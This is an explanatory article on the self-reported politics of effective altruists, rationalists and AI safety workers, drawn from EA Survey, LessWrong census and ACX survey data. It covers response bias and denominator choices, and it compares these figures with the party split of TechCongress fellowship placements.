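# The political leanings of AI safety communities and the party split of policy fellowship placements

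## Who is being counted, and what do the numbers measure?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research on AI systems or through laws and institutions. Many people who do this work come from two older, overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. In surveys of these groups, many respondents place themselves on the left, some call themselves libertarians, and few call themselves conservatives.

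TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in Congress, says on its *About Us* page that it has put equal numbers of fellows in Republican and Democratic offices in recent years. This figure describes the offices that host fellows, whereas the survey figures describe what people call themselves, so comparing the two does not show that fellows are more balanced than the community they come from.

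### Three groups without a membership list

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Reducing risk from AI is one of its main causes, along with global health, farm animals and pandemics. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's own forum, counts anyone who is trying to find better ways to help others as taking part, without requiring them to join anything, give a set amount or choose a particular problem. It puts the total at tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries.

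*EA Survey 2019*, by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that analyses the movement's main survey, gives a much smaller estimate of about 6,500 active members, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000. Of the respondents, 613 said they belonged to the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 said they belonged to a local group, while organisers estimated that these groups had 2,124 regular attendees. Both ratios are near 40%, so Rethink Priorities assumed that the survey reached 40% of heavily involved people. Since 926 respondents were in the top two of five levels of engagement, that assumption implies 2,315 people at those levels. Rethink Priorities had no such check for the next level down. Guessing that the survey reached 30% of those people gives about 4,800 members overall, and guessing 10% gives about 9,600.

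The closest thing EA has to a membership list is the list of people who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away part of one's income. It had 4,400 names at the time, and scaling up from it would have given an estimate of about 13,000 people in the movement. Rethink Priorities advised against this because many people who sign the pledge probably have no other tie to EA and may not identify with it. Even a random sample from the list would represent only pledgers.

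A survey of the general public would include too few effective altruists to measure their politics. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 10,357 US adults, a large sample for a poll, in its latest study of political attitudes. If there are 6,500 effective altruists, and about a third live in the US, as Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024*, a sample of that size would include about 0.1 effective altruists on average. Even if the movement were fifty times larger, the sample would include only four or five.

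The rationalist community consists of readers and writers around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX, formerly Slate Star Codex). They share an interest in probability, cognitive bias and reasoning well, and many of them worry about AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, defined the community in 2016 as people who met through LessWrong and who now befriend, work with and date one another. His definition appears in *Rationalist movement*, a wiki page whose editors warn that it dates from 2017. A social circle like this has no membership list. Counting readers instead gives a larger and looser group, and requires choosing which site's readers to count. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of the LessWrong community census, accepts either site's readership as a reasonable approximation.

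One way to count people who work on AI safety is by employer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 400 in total in 2022. The author made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The count excludes staff who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that the new edition had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100%; the author attributed part of the rise to a change of method. Counting by employer can also include people who may not consider themselves part of an AI safety community, such as the 50 counted at the European AI Office, a regulator.

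The three groups also share members. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* lists both AI alignment and effective altruism among the "branches and descendants" of LessWrong. Someone who reads the forum, has signed the giving pledge and works at a safety organisation can be counted in all three surveys. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were separate.

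### Policy fellowships and the two parties

A policy fellowship selects and trains people, usually pays them, and places them in a government office or think tank for a fixed term. TechCongress places technologists in Congress as technology advisers to members, for ten months if they are early in their careers and twelve if they are mid-career. It has placed 130 fellows since 2016. It covers technology in general, takes no money from technology companies and says it has no policy beliefs. More than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector afterwards, so for people who want more AI expertise in government, a fellowship is a way into a career as well as a year of useful work.

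Fellowship programmes care about access to both parties because majorities in the House and Senate change hands. Committees also keep separate majority and minority staffs, and most contested bills need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. A programme that worked with only one party would lose much of its reach whenever that party lost an election, and its former fellows would find many offices closed to them. Members who have hosted TechCongress fellows include the Republicans John Thune, Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren.

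### Five measures of one person's politics

Suppose that Maria, an invented machine-learning engineer, has moved to Maryland for a fellowship in the Senate.

| Measure | What it records | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Self-placed ideology | The label, or the point on a left–right scale, that she picks for herself | Libertarian |
| Party identification | The party she says she belongs to or feels close to | Neither |
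| Vote or registration | Her ballot, or her entry on the voter roll | Democratic |
| Political donations | The candidates and parties she gives money to | One Democrat and one Republican, for their work on AI bills |
| Party of the host office | The party of the senator she works for | Republican |

All five entries are accurate. Maria would count as a libertarian in a survey of AI safety workers, as a Democrat in a researcher's analysis of a voter file, and as a Republican placement on a fellowship's list.

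Self-placement is the easiest of these to collect. YouGov's *Political Ideology* (2024) asked US adults, "In general, how would you describe your own political viewpoint?", with answers ranging from "very liberal" through "moderate" to the conservative end. The EA Survey offers a scale from left to right, with "libertarian" as a separate answer. Two people who both tick "center left" may still disagree about immigration, or about how far the state should regulate business. Pew Research Center asked 30 questions about government, economics, immigration and other topics for its 2026 study, and sorted the public into nine groups by their answers. Community surveys seldom have room for that many questions, and the organiser of the LessWrong census was inclined to "axe" most of the politics section in 2025.

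Party identification measures attachment to a party, and many people vote for a party they feel no attachment to. Ballots are secret, so researchers know how people voted only if those people tell them. Registration is on record, but only some states register voters by party, and a person may register for tactical reasons. Maria registered as a Democrat because Maryland's Democratic primary is closed to outsiders and settles most local races where she lives. Donation records don't depend on survey responses, but they cover few people because federal campaigns generally need to name only donors who give more than $200 in an election cycle. A donation may also reflect only one issue.

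Unlike the other measures, the party of the host office describes the senator. It depends on which offices want a fellow and where the fellow is willing to work. We may still learn something about Maria from it, since she could have refused to work for a Republican, but we can't infer how she would answer a survey.

### Who answers, and out of how many

The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was an opt-in survey, meaning that anyone who saw it could answer and there was no random sample. The organiser posted a link, left it open into January 2026 and invited even people who considered themselves only "rationalist adjacent". The only reward was upvotes, which forum members customarily give to comments from people who say they took the survey.

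Pew, by contrast, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every US adult has some chance of selection. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that the figure was 3% when Pew put the same question to its random panel. Pew suspects that people who click through paid surveys to collect the reward inflated the opt-in result. An unpaid forum census gives such people little reason to take part, so the gap is a poor guide to the error in surveys of rationalists or effective altruists.

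The problem with community surveys is more likely to be who responds. Rethink Priorities expected heavily involved people to be more likely to come across the EA Survey and to finish it, and the sample did contain relatively few people with little involvement. If the two groups differ politically, the survey mostly reflects the politics of the heavily involved. Elsey and Moss also caution that encouragement from group leaders can raise the number of responses from a particular city or country.

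Differential non-response occurs when some groups are more likely than others to answer a survey. If a community is evenly divided, but half of its left-wingers reply and only a quarter of its right-wingers do, the respondents will be two-thirds left-wing. Even a random sample has this problem to some degree because, according to a report in the science magazine Undark, it includes only Americans who are willing to answer a pollster. Pollsters partly correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but nobody knows the true make-up of the effective altruism movement well enough to do the same for it.

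However, non-response alone is less likely to explain a large imbalance than a small one. For an evenly divided community to appear split ten to one in a survey, people on one side would have to respond at ten times the rate of people on the other. That could happen, but a three-to-two split would require a response rate only one and a half times as high.

A large sample does not fix the problem. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) reminded the American Association for Public Opinion Research of its own guidance, which warns against calling opt-in panels representative and describes a margin of sampling error for such samples as "misleading". A margin of error measures only the chance variation in a random sample, so a survey of two thousand volunteers can have a narrow margin and still be wrong.

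The percentage of survey respondents on the left depends on whether people who skipped the question are counted. If 60 of 100 respondents choose a left-wing label and 20 skip the question, the left makes up 60% of respondents but 75% of those who answered. Similarly, the party split of fellowship placements depends on whether the total includes fellows at think tanks, who do not work in a party's office.

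### The same labels in different countries

Most respondents to the EA Survey live outside the United States. Elsey and Moss report that in 2024, 34.4% lived in the US, 13.5% in the UK and 32% in the rest of Europe. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, the US share was 51.1%, or only 95 people.

In the United States, "liberal" describes the left of mainstream politics. In much of Europe it describes parties that want lower taxes and freer markets, such as Germany's Free Democrats or the Dutch VVD, which usually sit to the right of centre. Australia's Liberal Party is traditionally centre-right. "Libertarian" is even more ambiguous. To most Americans it means a small state, free markets and personal freedom, but nineteenth-century French anarchists used *libertaire* for a position hostile to both private property and the state, and some people on the European left still call themselves libertarian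 socialists. A survey with a single "libertarian" option groups them with free-market libertarians.

"Left" has a more consistent meaning across countries, though the political centre differs between them. British Conservative governments have run a tax-funded health service for decades, whereas an American politician who proposed one would be on the left of the Democratic Party. A British respondent who ticks "center" may therefore hold views on health care that an American would call left-wing. Comparing the EA Survey with the American public would probably understate the gap on health care, but it could overstate the gap on other subjects.

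Elsey and Moss acknowledge a similar weakness in the survey's question on race, whose default categories come mainly from the US and may not suit other places. American party identification means little outside the US, since a German has no reason to feel close to the Republicans or the Democrats. The fairest comparison with American voters would use only respondents who live in the US. Even then, 12.4% of the US residents in the 2024 survey came from another country, and those who are not citizens cannot vote in federal elections.

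## How left-leaning are effective altruists, and has that changed?

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 EA Survey, which received 2,078 responses, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or center left, and 4.5% on the right or center right. That is about 15.6 left-leaning respondents for every right-leaning one. Another 11.9% chose the center, and 7.3% called themselves libertarians. Counting every libertarian as right-wing would lower the ratio to about six to one.

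These are the newest published figures. Rethink Priorities sent invitations to the survey in December 2024 and released the demographic results in February 2025. It planned an interim survey for 2025 and the next full one for 2026. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still uses the 2024 responses, and a reader asked in the comments why there had been no survey in 2025.

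The answers therefore predate a change in how the American right views the movement. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Right-leaning members may since have become less willing to stay, or to say in a survey that they belong.

### The question and the people who see it

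Respondents choose one answer from "left", "center left", "center", "center right", "right", "libertarian" and "other", or tick "prefer not to answer". A right-wing libertarian has to choose between "libertarian" and a right-leaning answer, so the right-leaning share leaves out some people an American pollster would count as right-wing.

One reader of the 2024 results complained that a single scale makes the movement look more uniform than it is. Rethink Priorities agreed that finer questions would be interesting and said it might put some in the interim survey. The main survey has little room, and Rethink Priorities prefers to keep the old wording so that results can be compared across years. The survey has included a question about politics since 2014, except in 2020, when it was dropped to save space.

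The survey began as a project of Rethink Charity, then called .impact, and Rethink Priorities later took it over, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, a reference page on the movement's forum. The organisers have always recruited by spreading a link. Hurford, Reese and colleagues report in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that they posted it on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, sent it to mailing lists and asked people to pass it on. They failed to get it distributed by GiveWell, which recommends charities, or by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. About half of the respondents they could trace had found the survey through LessWrong.

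Respondents differed by how they reached the survey. Among those who came from LessWrong, 33% were students and 21% were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 53% and 35% of those who came from the main Facebook group. Political views may well differ between channels too, in which case a change in who shares the link could shift the results without anyone changing their mind. By 2018 the channels had changed. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, Whetstone and Hurford thank the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators, a London group and Scott Alexander for help with distribution.

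Hurford and colleagues also tried to draw a random sample. They messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250, but only 28 took the survey. These 28 did not differ significantly in age, gender, diet or preferred causes from the 165 people who had come through the group's ordinary link. However, Hurford and colleagues note that the sample was too small for most tests to be useful. Even a gap of nearly 20 points in the share of students was not significant.

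Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* also excluded some people after they had answered. It kept only respondents who said that they broadly subscribed to the ideas of effective altruism, that they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists, and that their answers were sincere. That left 2,513 of 2,987 people. About 360 had said no to one of the first two questions. A conservative who gives to the movement's favourite charities but rejects the label would therefore be missing from that year's political percentages.

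### Why the 2022 share was both 63.6% and 76.6%

The previous survey, Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, showed a larger skew. Of its 3,567 respondents, 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right, a ratio of about 26 to 1. The left-leaning group split almost evenly between "left" (36.8% of respondents) and "center left" (39.8%).

When the results first appeared, some charts gave the left-leaning share as 63.6%, and a reader asked which number was right. Both were correct. The lower figure was a percentage of everyone who took the survey, while the higher one covered only people who answered the question on politics. Sleegers and Moss then changed all the charts to exclude people who gave no answer. Together, the two figures imply that about 2,270 people leaned left, out of roughly 2,960 who answered and 3,567 who took part.

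They thought the change was harmless because about as many people answered the politics question as answered other questions at a similar point in the survey, so there was no sign that politics in particular discouraged people from answering. But that check covers only people who had already started the survey, and it compares only totals, so it can't show whether those who skipped the question had different politics from those who answered.

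A later analysis by Rethink Priorities is detailed enough to put a limit on the problem. It covers about 3,200 of the 2022 respondents, those who had logged in or left an email address. Of these, 187 never reached the politics question, 87 saw it and left it blank, and 197 ticked "prefer not to answer". The first group probably ran out of time or patience. The last group is the most likely to include people hiding an unpopular view. If all 197 were right-leaning, which is surely an overestimate, the right-leaning share would rise from 2.9% to 9.4% and the left-leaning share would fall to about 72%. Left-leaning respondents would still outnumber right-leaning ones by more than seven to one.

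In 2017 the choice of denominator mattered even more. Gertsch and Barnett (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, counted 682 people on the left or center left, 212 who chose the center, the right or "libertarian", and 943 with no stated position. The last group included 785 who had not answered at all. Many of them may never have seen the question, since 554 people took a shorter version of that year's survey that dealt mainly with donations. The same 682 people make up:

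- 37% of everyone counted
- 65% once the 785 are left out, which is the published figure
- 69% if those who declined to say are left out as well
- 76% of those who chose a place on the scale or "libertarian"

### The trend on one denominator

The headline percentages in successive reports aren't directly comparable because the denominator kept changing. For example, Whetstone's demographics report in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* gives 61% for the left, but that counts people who did not answer the question. Without them the figure was 71%, according to a footnote the following year. The last column below gives the figures for all five surveys as a share of respondents who gave a political position, including "other".

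| Survey | Respondents | Left-leaning, as first published | Left-leaning, of those who gave a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,837 | 64.8% | 69% |
| 2018 | 2,607 | 61% | 71% |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 72% | 72% |
| 2022 | 3,567 | 63.6% and 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 70% |

On this basis, the left-leaning share rose slowly until 2019, jumped in 2022 and then returned to about its 2017 level, so there is no long decline. The right-leaning share has stayed tiny, at about 3.5% in 2017, just over 3% in 2019, 2.9% in 2022 and 4.5% in 2024. The 2024 figure is the highest, but it represents fewer than a hundred people.

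The larger change since 2022 is within the left. Rethink Priorities reports that the "left" share of respondents fell by 28.8%, which would take it from 36.8% to about 26%. "Center left" would then make up about 44% in 2024, up from 39.8%. The center also grew, from about 8% to 11.9%.

Figures for the first two surveys are harder to find. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* by .impact, launched that November, asked about politics, but the report left out the answers. Rethink Priorities' comparison of all the years since 2014 shows a steady rise in "center left" and a larger share of libertarians in the early surveys than in recent ones. Some of the fall in the libertarian share may come from recruitment, since so much of the first sample came from LessWrong and later organisers could recruit through more channels.

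### Countries, cities and causes

The skew appears in more than one country. In 2022, 77% of US respondents leaned left and 2.1% leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1, which is higher than for the survey as a whole. In each of the countries with the most respondents, at least about 35% chose "left". In France, more respondents chose "left" than "center left". This weakens the suggestion that the movement's left-wingers are mostly Americans who use the word to mean moderate liberalism, although French and American respondents may still mean different things by it.

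Gertsch and Barnett found that in 2017 the San Francisco Bay Area, despite its reputation as a libertarian stronghold, had the highest left-leaning share of the five largest cities for effective altruism, at 82.9%. London followed at 80.9%, then Oxford at 76.9%, Boston at 73.5% and New York at 63.6%. The groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant.

They also compared what the 682 left-leaning respondents and the 212 others thought the movement should work on. Left-leaning respondents were twice as likely to rate environmentalism at or near the top (42% to 21%) and also favored animal welfare more (41% to 28%). They were slightly less likely to rate AI that highly (42% to 47%), but chance could produce a five-point gap in groups of this size. Even if the gap is real, effective altruists who cared most about AI had much the same politics as the rest, at least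 in 2017. About 74% of those who rated AI highly leaned left, compared with 76% of the two groups combined.

AI has become more central since then. Ballan reports that around 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and that highly engaged respondents gave AI higher ratings than less engaged ones. Engagement predicted priorities far better than demographic traits did.

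### Did the leftists leave?

The number of survey responses fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024, so a political group's share could rise even if fewer of its members responded. One reader of the 2024 results noticed that the survey had about 300 fewer center-left respondents than before, even though their percentage had gone up. The reader doubted that many people had changed their politics in two years, and thought it more likely that a large number of leftists had quit over the movement's recent scandals.

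Rethink Priorities could test this because most respondents log in or leave an email address. It checked whether the people who did so in 2022 responded again in 2024 and, if so, what they answered.

| Answer in 2022 | People | Not found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 77% |
| Center left | 1,083 | 73% |
| Center | 210 | 74% |
| Center right | 61 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 83% |
| Libertarian | 152 | 72% |

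About three-quarters of every large group had dropped out. Rethink Priorities concluded that leftists were no more likely to drop out than others, and found weak evidence that people right of center were more likely to. But the groups right of center are very small. If three more of the 18 people on the "right" had come back, their dropout rate would have been 67%, the lowest in the table.

Respondents who came back had often changed their answer. Of the 228 returning respondents who had chosen "left" in 2022, 154 chose it again and 61, or 27%, moved to "center left". Only seven of 292 moved the other way, from "center left" to "left". The two flows should have been closer in size if respondents were just wavering between neighbouring labels. Another 32 people moved from "center left" to "center", and one moved back.

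The conclusion that leftists did not leave is a little too strong. The gap between 77% and 73% is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of a thousand. People who chose "left" made up 37% of the tracked respondents who stated a position in 2022, but 33.5% of those who were found again, so greater losses among leftists would lower the "left" share by three or four points. Changes of answer had a larger effect. They brought the share down to about 24%, plus whatever "left" gained from the libertarian, "other" and right-leaning groups, whose changes Rethink Priorities did not report in full.

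Departures explain none of the fall in the combined left-leaning share. People who leaned left in 2022 made up 77% of the tracked respondents at the start and 77% of those who returned, because better retention on the center left balanced the extra losses on the left. Among the about 680 people who returned, the left-leaning group lost a net 50 because people changed their answers. That is around seven points, roughly the whole fall from 76.6% to 70%, unless many people moved into the left-leaning group from the groups without published figures.

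So the reader's explanation mostly fails for the people who can be tracked, but only about 730 people could be matched across the two surveys. That is little more than a third of the 2024 sample, and the rest were either new to the survey or impossible to identify. Right-leaning respondents made up 4.5% of the 2024 sample, or about 90 people. At most 12 of the matched people had stayed right of center and six are known to have moved there, so most of the 90 must have been unmatched.

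Some people who disappear from the data will have skipped the 2024 survey or given a new email address, rather than left the movement. Rethink Priorities argues that a difference between political groups would still be informative, since leftists have no obvious reason to change their email addresses more than others do. It adds that just over 90% of respondents in each year could be tracked, so the tracked group is not a narrow selection.

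Another reader suggested that 2022 was an unusual year. The "left" share was higher that year than the three previous surveys would predict, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal, although the 2024 share was still below the earlier trend. The combined figures fit this explanation well, since 70% is close to the 69 to 72% of 2017 to 2019. But random sampling alone can't explain the unusual 2022 result. Two random samples of these sizes would differ by less than three points 95% of the time, and the actual difference was more than six. Either the 2022 survey reached a different mix of people, or the same people described themselves differently that year. The tracked respondents' answers support the second explanation, since a different mix would not make individuals change their answers.

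Gertsch and Barnett matched respondents from 2015 to 2017 and also found that 27% of those on the "left" had moved to "centre left". Another 46% of the "centre" had moved to "centre left", and 6% of the "centre left" had moved to the "centre". These percentages match 3 people out of 11, 6 out of 13 and 1 out of 17, so the groups may have been tiny. If the pattern is real, effective altruists may tend to moderate their label as they get older or stay longer, while newcomers join the "left". That would explain why the total has hardly changed since 2017 even though individuals have moved.

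### How much could unequal response hide?

Rethink Priorities again cautioned in its 2024 report that it can't measure how representative the survey is, and that the results are probably least reliable for less engaged people. Whetstone wrote that the 2018 survey mainly reached people who follow the movement's own media, so the real demographics probably differ from the reported ones. Whetstone also called the politics question "somewhat limited" because it didn't account for how political views vary between countries.

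If less engaged members are also more conservative, the survey will overstate how far the movement as a whole leans left. Of every 1,000 respondents in 2024, 700 leaned left, 45 leaned right and 255 gave some other answer. Suppose 40% of left-leaning members answered the survey, the rate Rethink Priorities assumed for heavily involved people in 2019, but only 10% of right-leaning members did. The 700 would then represent 1,750 people and the 45 would represent 450, so the true ratio of left to right would be about 3.9 to 1 instead of 15.6 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other response rates, assuming everyone who is not right-leaning answers at the same rate.

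| Response rate of right-leaning members, relative to others | Left-leaning share of the movement | Right-leaning share of the movement | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70% | 4.5% | 15.6 to 1 |
| Half | 67% | 9% | 7.8 to 1 |
| A quarter | 62% | 16% | 3.9 to 1 |
| A tenth | 50% | 32% | 1.6 to 1 |
| About a sixteenth | 42% | 42% | 1 to 1 |

Low response from right-leaning members would affect the left-leaning share far less than the ratio of left to right. If they answer the survey at a quarter of the usual rate, correcting for that more than triples their share from 4.5%, but the left still has over 60%. The 4.5% figure is therefore much less reliable than the left-leaning share, and it is safer to say that most effective altruists lean left than to say how rare conservatives are.

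The respondents tracked from 2022 to 2024 give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Of the 79 who were right of center in 2022, 12 (15%) were found again in 2024, compared with 25% of those who leaned left. Right-leaning people therefore returned at about three-fifths the rate of left-leaning people. If they were also about three-fifths as likely to answer the survey at all, the true left-to-right ratio in 2024 would be about 9.5 to 1.

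That estimate rests on 12 people, and it could be wrong in either direction. All 79 had taken an effective altruism survey at least once, so they may be more willing to respond than right-leaning members who have never taken one. But some of those who stopped responding have probably left the movement, and the ratio should exclude former members.

The survey provides little evidence about why people on the right might leave, because it has always reached so few of them. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2018 how welcoming people found the movement, only nine respondents placed themselves on the "right", too few to draw any conclusion about how they were treated. Libertarians seemed content, and only 0.65% of them called the movement very unwelcoming, but those who felt that way would have had little reason to stay and fill in the survey.

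## Are rationalists liberals, libertarians or something else?

Rationalists are mostly liberals, libertarians and social democrats, and few are conservatives. In the 2024 LessWrong census, which had 279 respondents, 36.4% of those who chose a political label were liberals, 27.5% libertarians, 17.8% social democrats and 5.0% conservatives. The libertarian share is almost four times the 7.3% in the EA Survey of the same year. Some of that gap may come from different answer options, since people with libertarian sympathies can also choose "center left" or "center right" in the EA Survey.

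### The LessWrong census since 2011

Volunteers have run the census in most years since 2009. The number of respondents rose from 1,503 in 2014 to a peak of 3,083 in 2016, then fell to 61 in 2020. The percentages below for 2022 to 2024 exclude people who skipped the question.

| Census | Respondents | Liberal | Libertarian | Socialist or social democrat | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 34.5% | 32.3% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
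| 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 33.9% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |

The ranking in 2024 was the same as in 2011. Libertarians and socialists had each lost a few points, but the list of options had also grown. In 2011 people could choose only "liberal", "libertarian", "socialist", "conservative" or "communist". Of the 2024 respondents, 24 (9.3%) picked a label that was not on the old list, such as "green party", "anarchist" or "reactionary", and in 2011 they would have had to choose something else or skip the question.

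In the 2022 census, unlike the others, libertarians outnumbered liberals, by 56 to 45. This is more likely to be due to the small sample than to the write-in option that the organiser had included under "other" by mistake. Even if the two groups were equally common among LessWrong users, a random sample of 165 answers would produce a gap of eleven people or more about a quarter of the time. The organiser suspected that the write-in option had drawn votes away from the liberals, but *2022 Survey Results* lists only ten people under "other". If all ten had been liberals, libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55.

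The mix of respondents also changed from one census to the next. The organiser deliberately kept the 2022 census on LessWrong, and 172 of its 186 responses came in the first week. In 2023 the organiser asked people elsewhere to share the link, and 16.7% of respondents came from the chat service Discord. The 2024 census had less publicity and drew more regulars. That year 51.7% of respondents had taken an earlier census, up from 30.7% in 2023. About 27% had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page, which the organiser called an obvious selection effect.

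About half of the respondents in each of the last three censuses lived in the United States. The organiser charted the American answers separately and found a smaller share of libertarians and a larger share of social democrats than in the full sample. We might have expected the opposite, since "libertarian" is a more familiar label in the United States. The organiser was surprised enough to check whether the filter had been set the wrong way round, and it hadn't.

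Only some of these people have much to do with AI safety. In 2024, 62 of the 260 who answered said they were members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 said "sorta". The census did not report the politics of those 62 separately.

The organiser planned to analyse the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* in late January 2026. According to *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, the first draft of the survey copied the 2024 questions. If the organiser kept the political labels when later cutting questions, the two years' results should be easy to compare.

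### How the list of labels affects the answer

In 2011, 26.6% of respondents called themselves socialists. The census replaced "socialist" with "social democrat" in 2014, and by 2022 it offered both. In 2023, 110 people picked "social democrat" and 31 picked "socialist", for a combined share of 28.6%, close to the 2011 figure. Most of the "socialists" of 2011 were probably social democrats who had no closer option, so the smaller share picking "socialist" in 2023 doesn't show that socialism has collapsed among rationalists.

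The census's list of political labels has never included an option for the centre. In 2023 a separate box let people describe their politics in their own words, and 17 wrote some version of "centrist" while 16 wrote "none". The EA Survey does offer "center", and 11.9% chose it in 2024. Some people whom the census counts as liberals or libertarians would probably choose a centrist option if it had one.

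"Liberal" also covers more than one position. "Classical liberal" and "social liberal" were both common write-in answers in 2024. Classical liberals want free markets and limited government, which is close to libertarianism, whereas social liberals accept a larger welfare state. If both ticked "liberal" in the main question, the two largest groups are less distinct than the percentages suggest.

The examples printed next to a political label can affect survey answers as much as the label itself. Scott Alexander's reader surveys used to offer the option "neoreactionary, such as Singapore". Neoreactionaries reject democracy and want a more hierarchical government. Alexander came to think the option was attracting people who just admired Singapore. In 2022 he changed the example to the writings of Curtis Yarvin, the blogger most associated with the movement, and the neoreactionary share fell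 by more than half.

Alexander attributed the fall to the new wording, but that probably explains only part of it. The share choosing "alt-right", a far-right label whose definition had not changed in a similar way, fell by about a third in the same survey. If real support for neoreaction had also dropped by a third, the new wording would account for a further fall of at least a quarter.

Like Rethink Priorities, an early organiser of the LessWrong census was reluctant to improve the politics question if that meant losing comparisons with previous years. A reader suggested asking both versions for one year, which would show how people who chose each old label answered the new question. That would have separated the effect of the 2014 change to the question from any real shift in respondents' politics.

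### What people with these labels believe

Respondents have to pick one label, but the census has also asked about particular issues. *2022 Survey Results* gives average answers on scales from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint:

| Issue | Average | What 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 4.2 | Pro-choice |
| Immigration | 4.1 | Open |
| Basic income | 3.7 | Strongly support |
| Feminism | 3.4 | Very favourable |
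| Minimum wage | 2.8 | Higher |
| Taxes | 2.7 | Higher |

The average respondent is well to the left of the American centre on abortion and immigration, leans slightly towards the free market on taxes and the minimum wage, and likes the idea of a universal basic income. Neither American party offers this combination. Support for a basic income can fit with free-market views, since some libertarians favour it as a simpler replacement for other welfare programmes.

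An average near the midpoint may hide a split. Libertarians who want much lower taxes and social democrats who want higher ones would average out to something like 2.7, even if few people held a moderate view. The answers varied enough for this to be possible.

The 2023 census asked people how much they agreed with a set of political statements. Agreement that the government knows how to balance costs and benefits averaged 2.0 out of 5, so distrust of government extends well beyond the quarter who call themselves libertarians. Agreement that global warming makes climate science critically important averaged 3.9. Respondents were close to neutral on whether a "woke culture" had taken over academia (3.2) and on whether differences between men's and women's jobs and incomes show widespread sexism (2.8).

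Respondents to the 2024 census were similarly suspicious of central power. About 61% wanted power to be more dispersed and 8% more centralised. When asked which political identity they found hardest to empathise with, 48 of the 215 who answered said communists, 47 reactionaries and 22 conservatives. Only seven named liberals, four libertarians and two social democrats. Members of these last three groups, which are the largest, seem to find one another's politics fairly easy to understand, despite their disagreements about the state.

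### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

Alexander's surveys of his Astral Codex Ten readers are more than twenty times the size of the latest LessWrong census. *ACX Survey Results 2024* had 5,981 respondents, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975. But only 12.7% of respondents in 2025 said they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, while 43.6% said "sorta" and 43.6% said no.

Slate Star Codex readers place themselves on a scale from 1 (far left) to 10 (far right), with a midpoint of 5.5, so nobody can choose the exact centre. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports an average of 4.55 across 5,335 answers, with 58.9% of readers clearly left of centre, 9.1% at 5, just left of the midpoint, and 31.9% on the right. In 2024, nearly 70% were on the left half of the scale, and the most common labels were "liberal", "social democratic" and "libertarian", in that order. Libertarians came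 second in the 2024 LessWrong census.

The blog's readers who identified as Less Wrongers in 2024 leaned slightly further left than its readership as a whole. Far fewer of them were conservatives, neoreactionaries or alt-right supporters, and many more were liberals or libertarians. Using the whole readership as a stand-in for rationalists will therefore overstate how many rationalists are conservative.

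Among readers who identified as effective altruists, almost 50% were liberals, 30.5% social democrats, 15.3% libertarians and 4% conservatives. On the ten-point scale, 16.4% of them were right of centre, several times the right-leaning share in the EA Survey. Readers of this blog may be more right-wing than other effective altruists, but the scale also contributes to the gap. More than half of the 16.4% chose the point just right of the middle, and some of them would probably have picked "center" or "libertarian" in the EA Survey.

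In a small comparison in 2017, two groups with almost the same average position on a left–right scale disagreed about the minimum wage, one of the main economic questions that divide left from right. Alexander paid 100 people in the US and UK to take a version of the survey through Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money. Slate Star Codex reports that their average position was 4.5, almost identical to that of his readers. But nearly all the paid respondents supported the minimum wage, while readers averaged 2.9 out of 5 on whether it should be higher.

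Very few readers like Donald Trump. In 2024, 4.3% rated him favourably, meaning a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and in 2025, 7.4% did. If nearly everyone answered the question, the number rose from about 260 people to about 440, which is far too large a rise to be sampling chance. Alexander attributed it to Trump's election victory and "political rehabilitation", but a change in who took the survey could also explain it. Readers answered the 2025 survey around the turn of the year, before Trump returned to office, so it does not measure their opinion of his second term.

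### Are 65% of readers Democrats?

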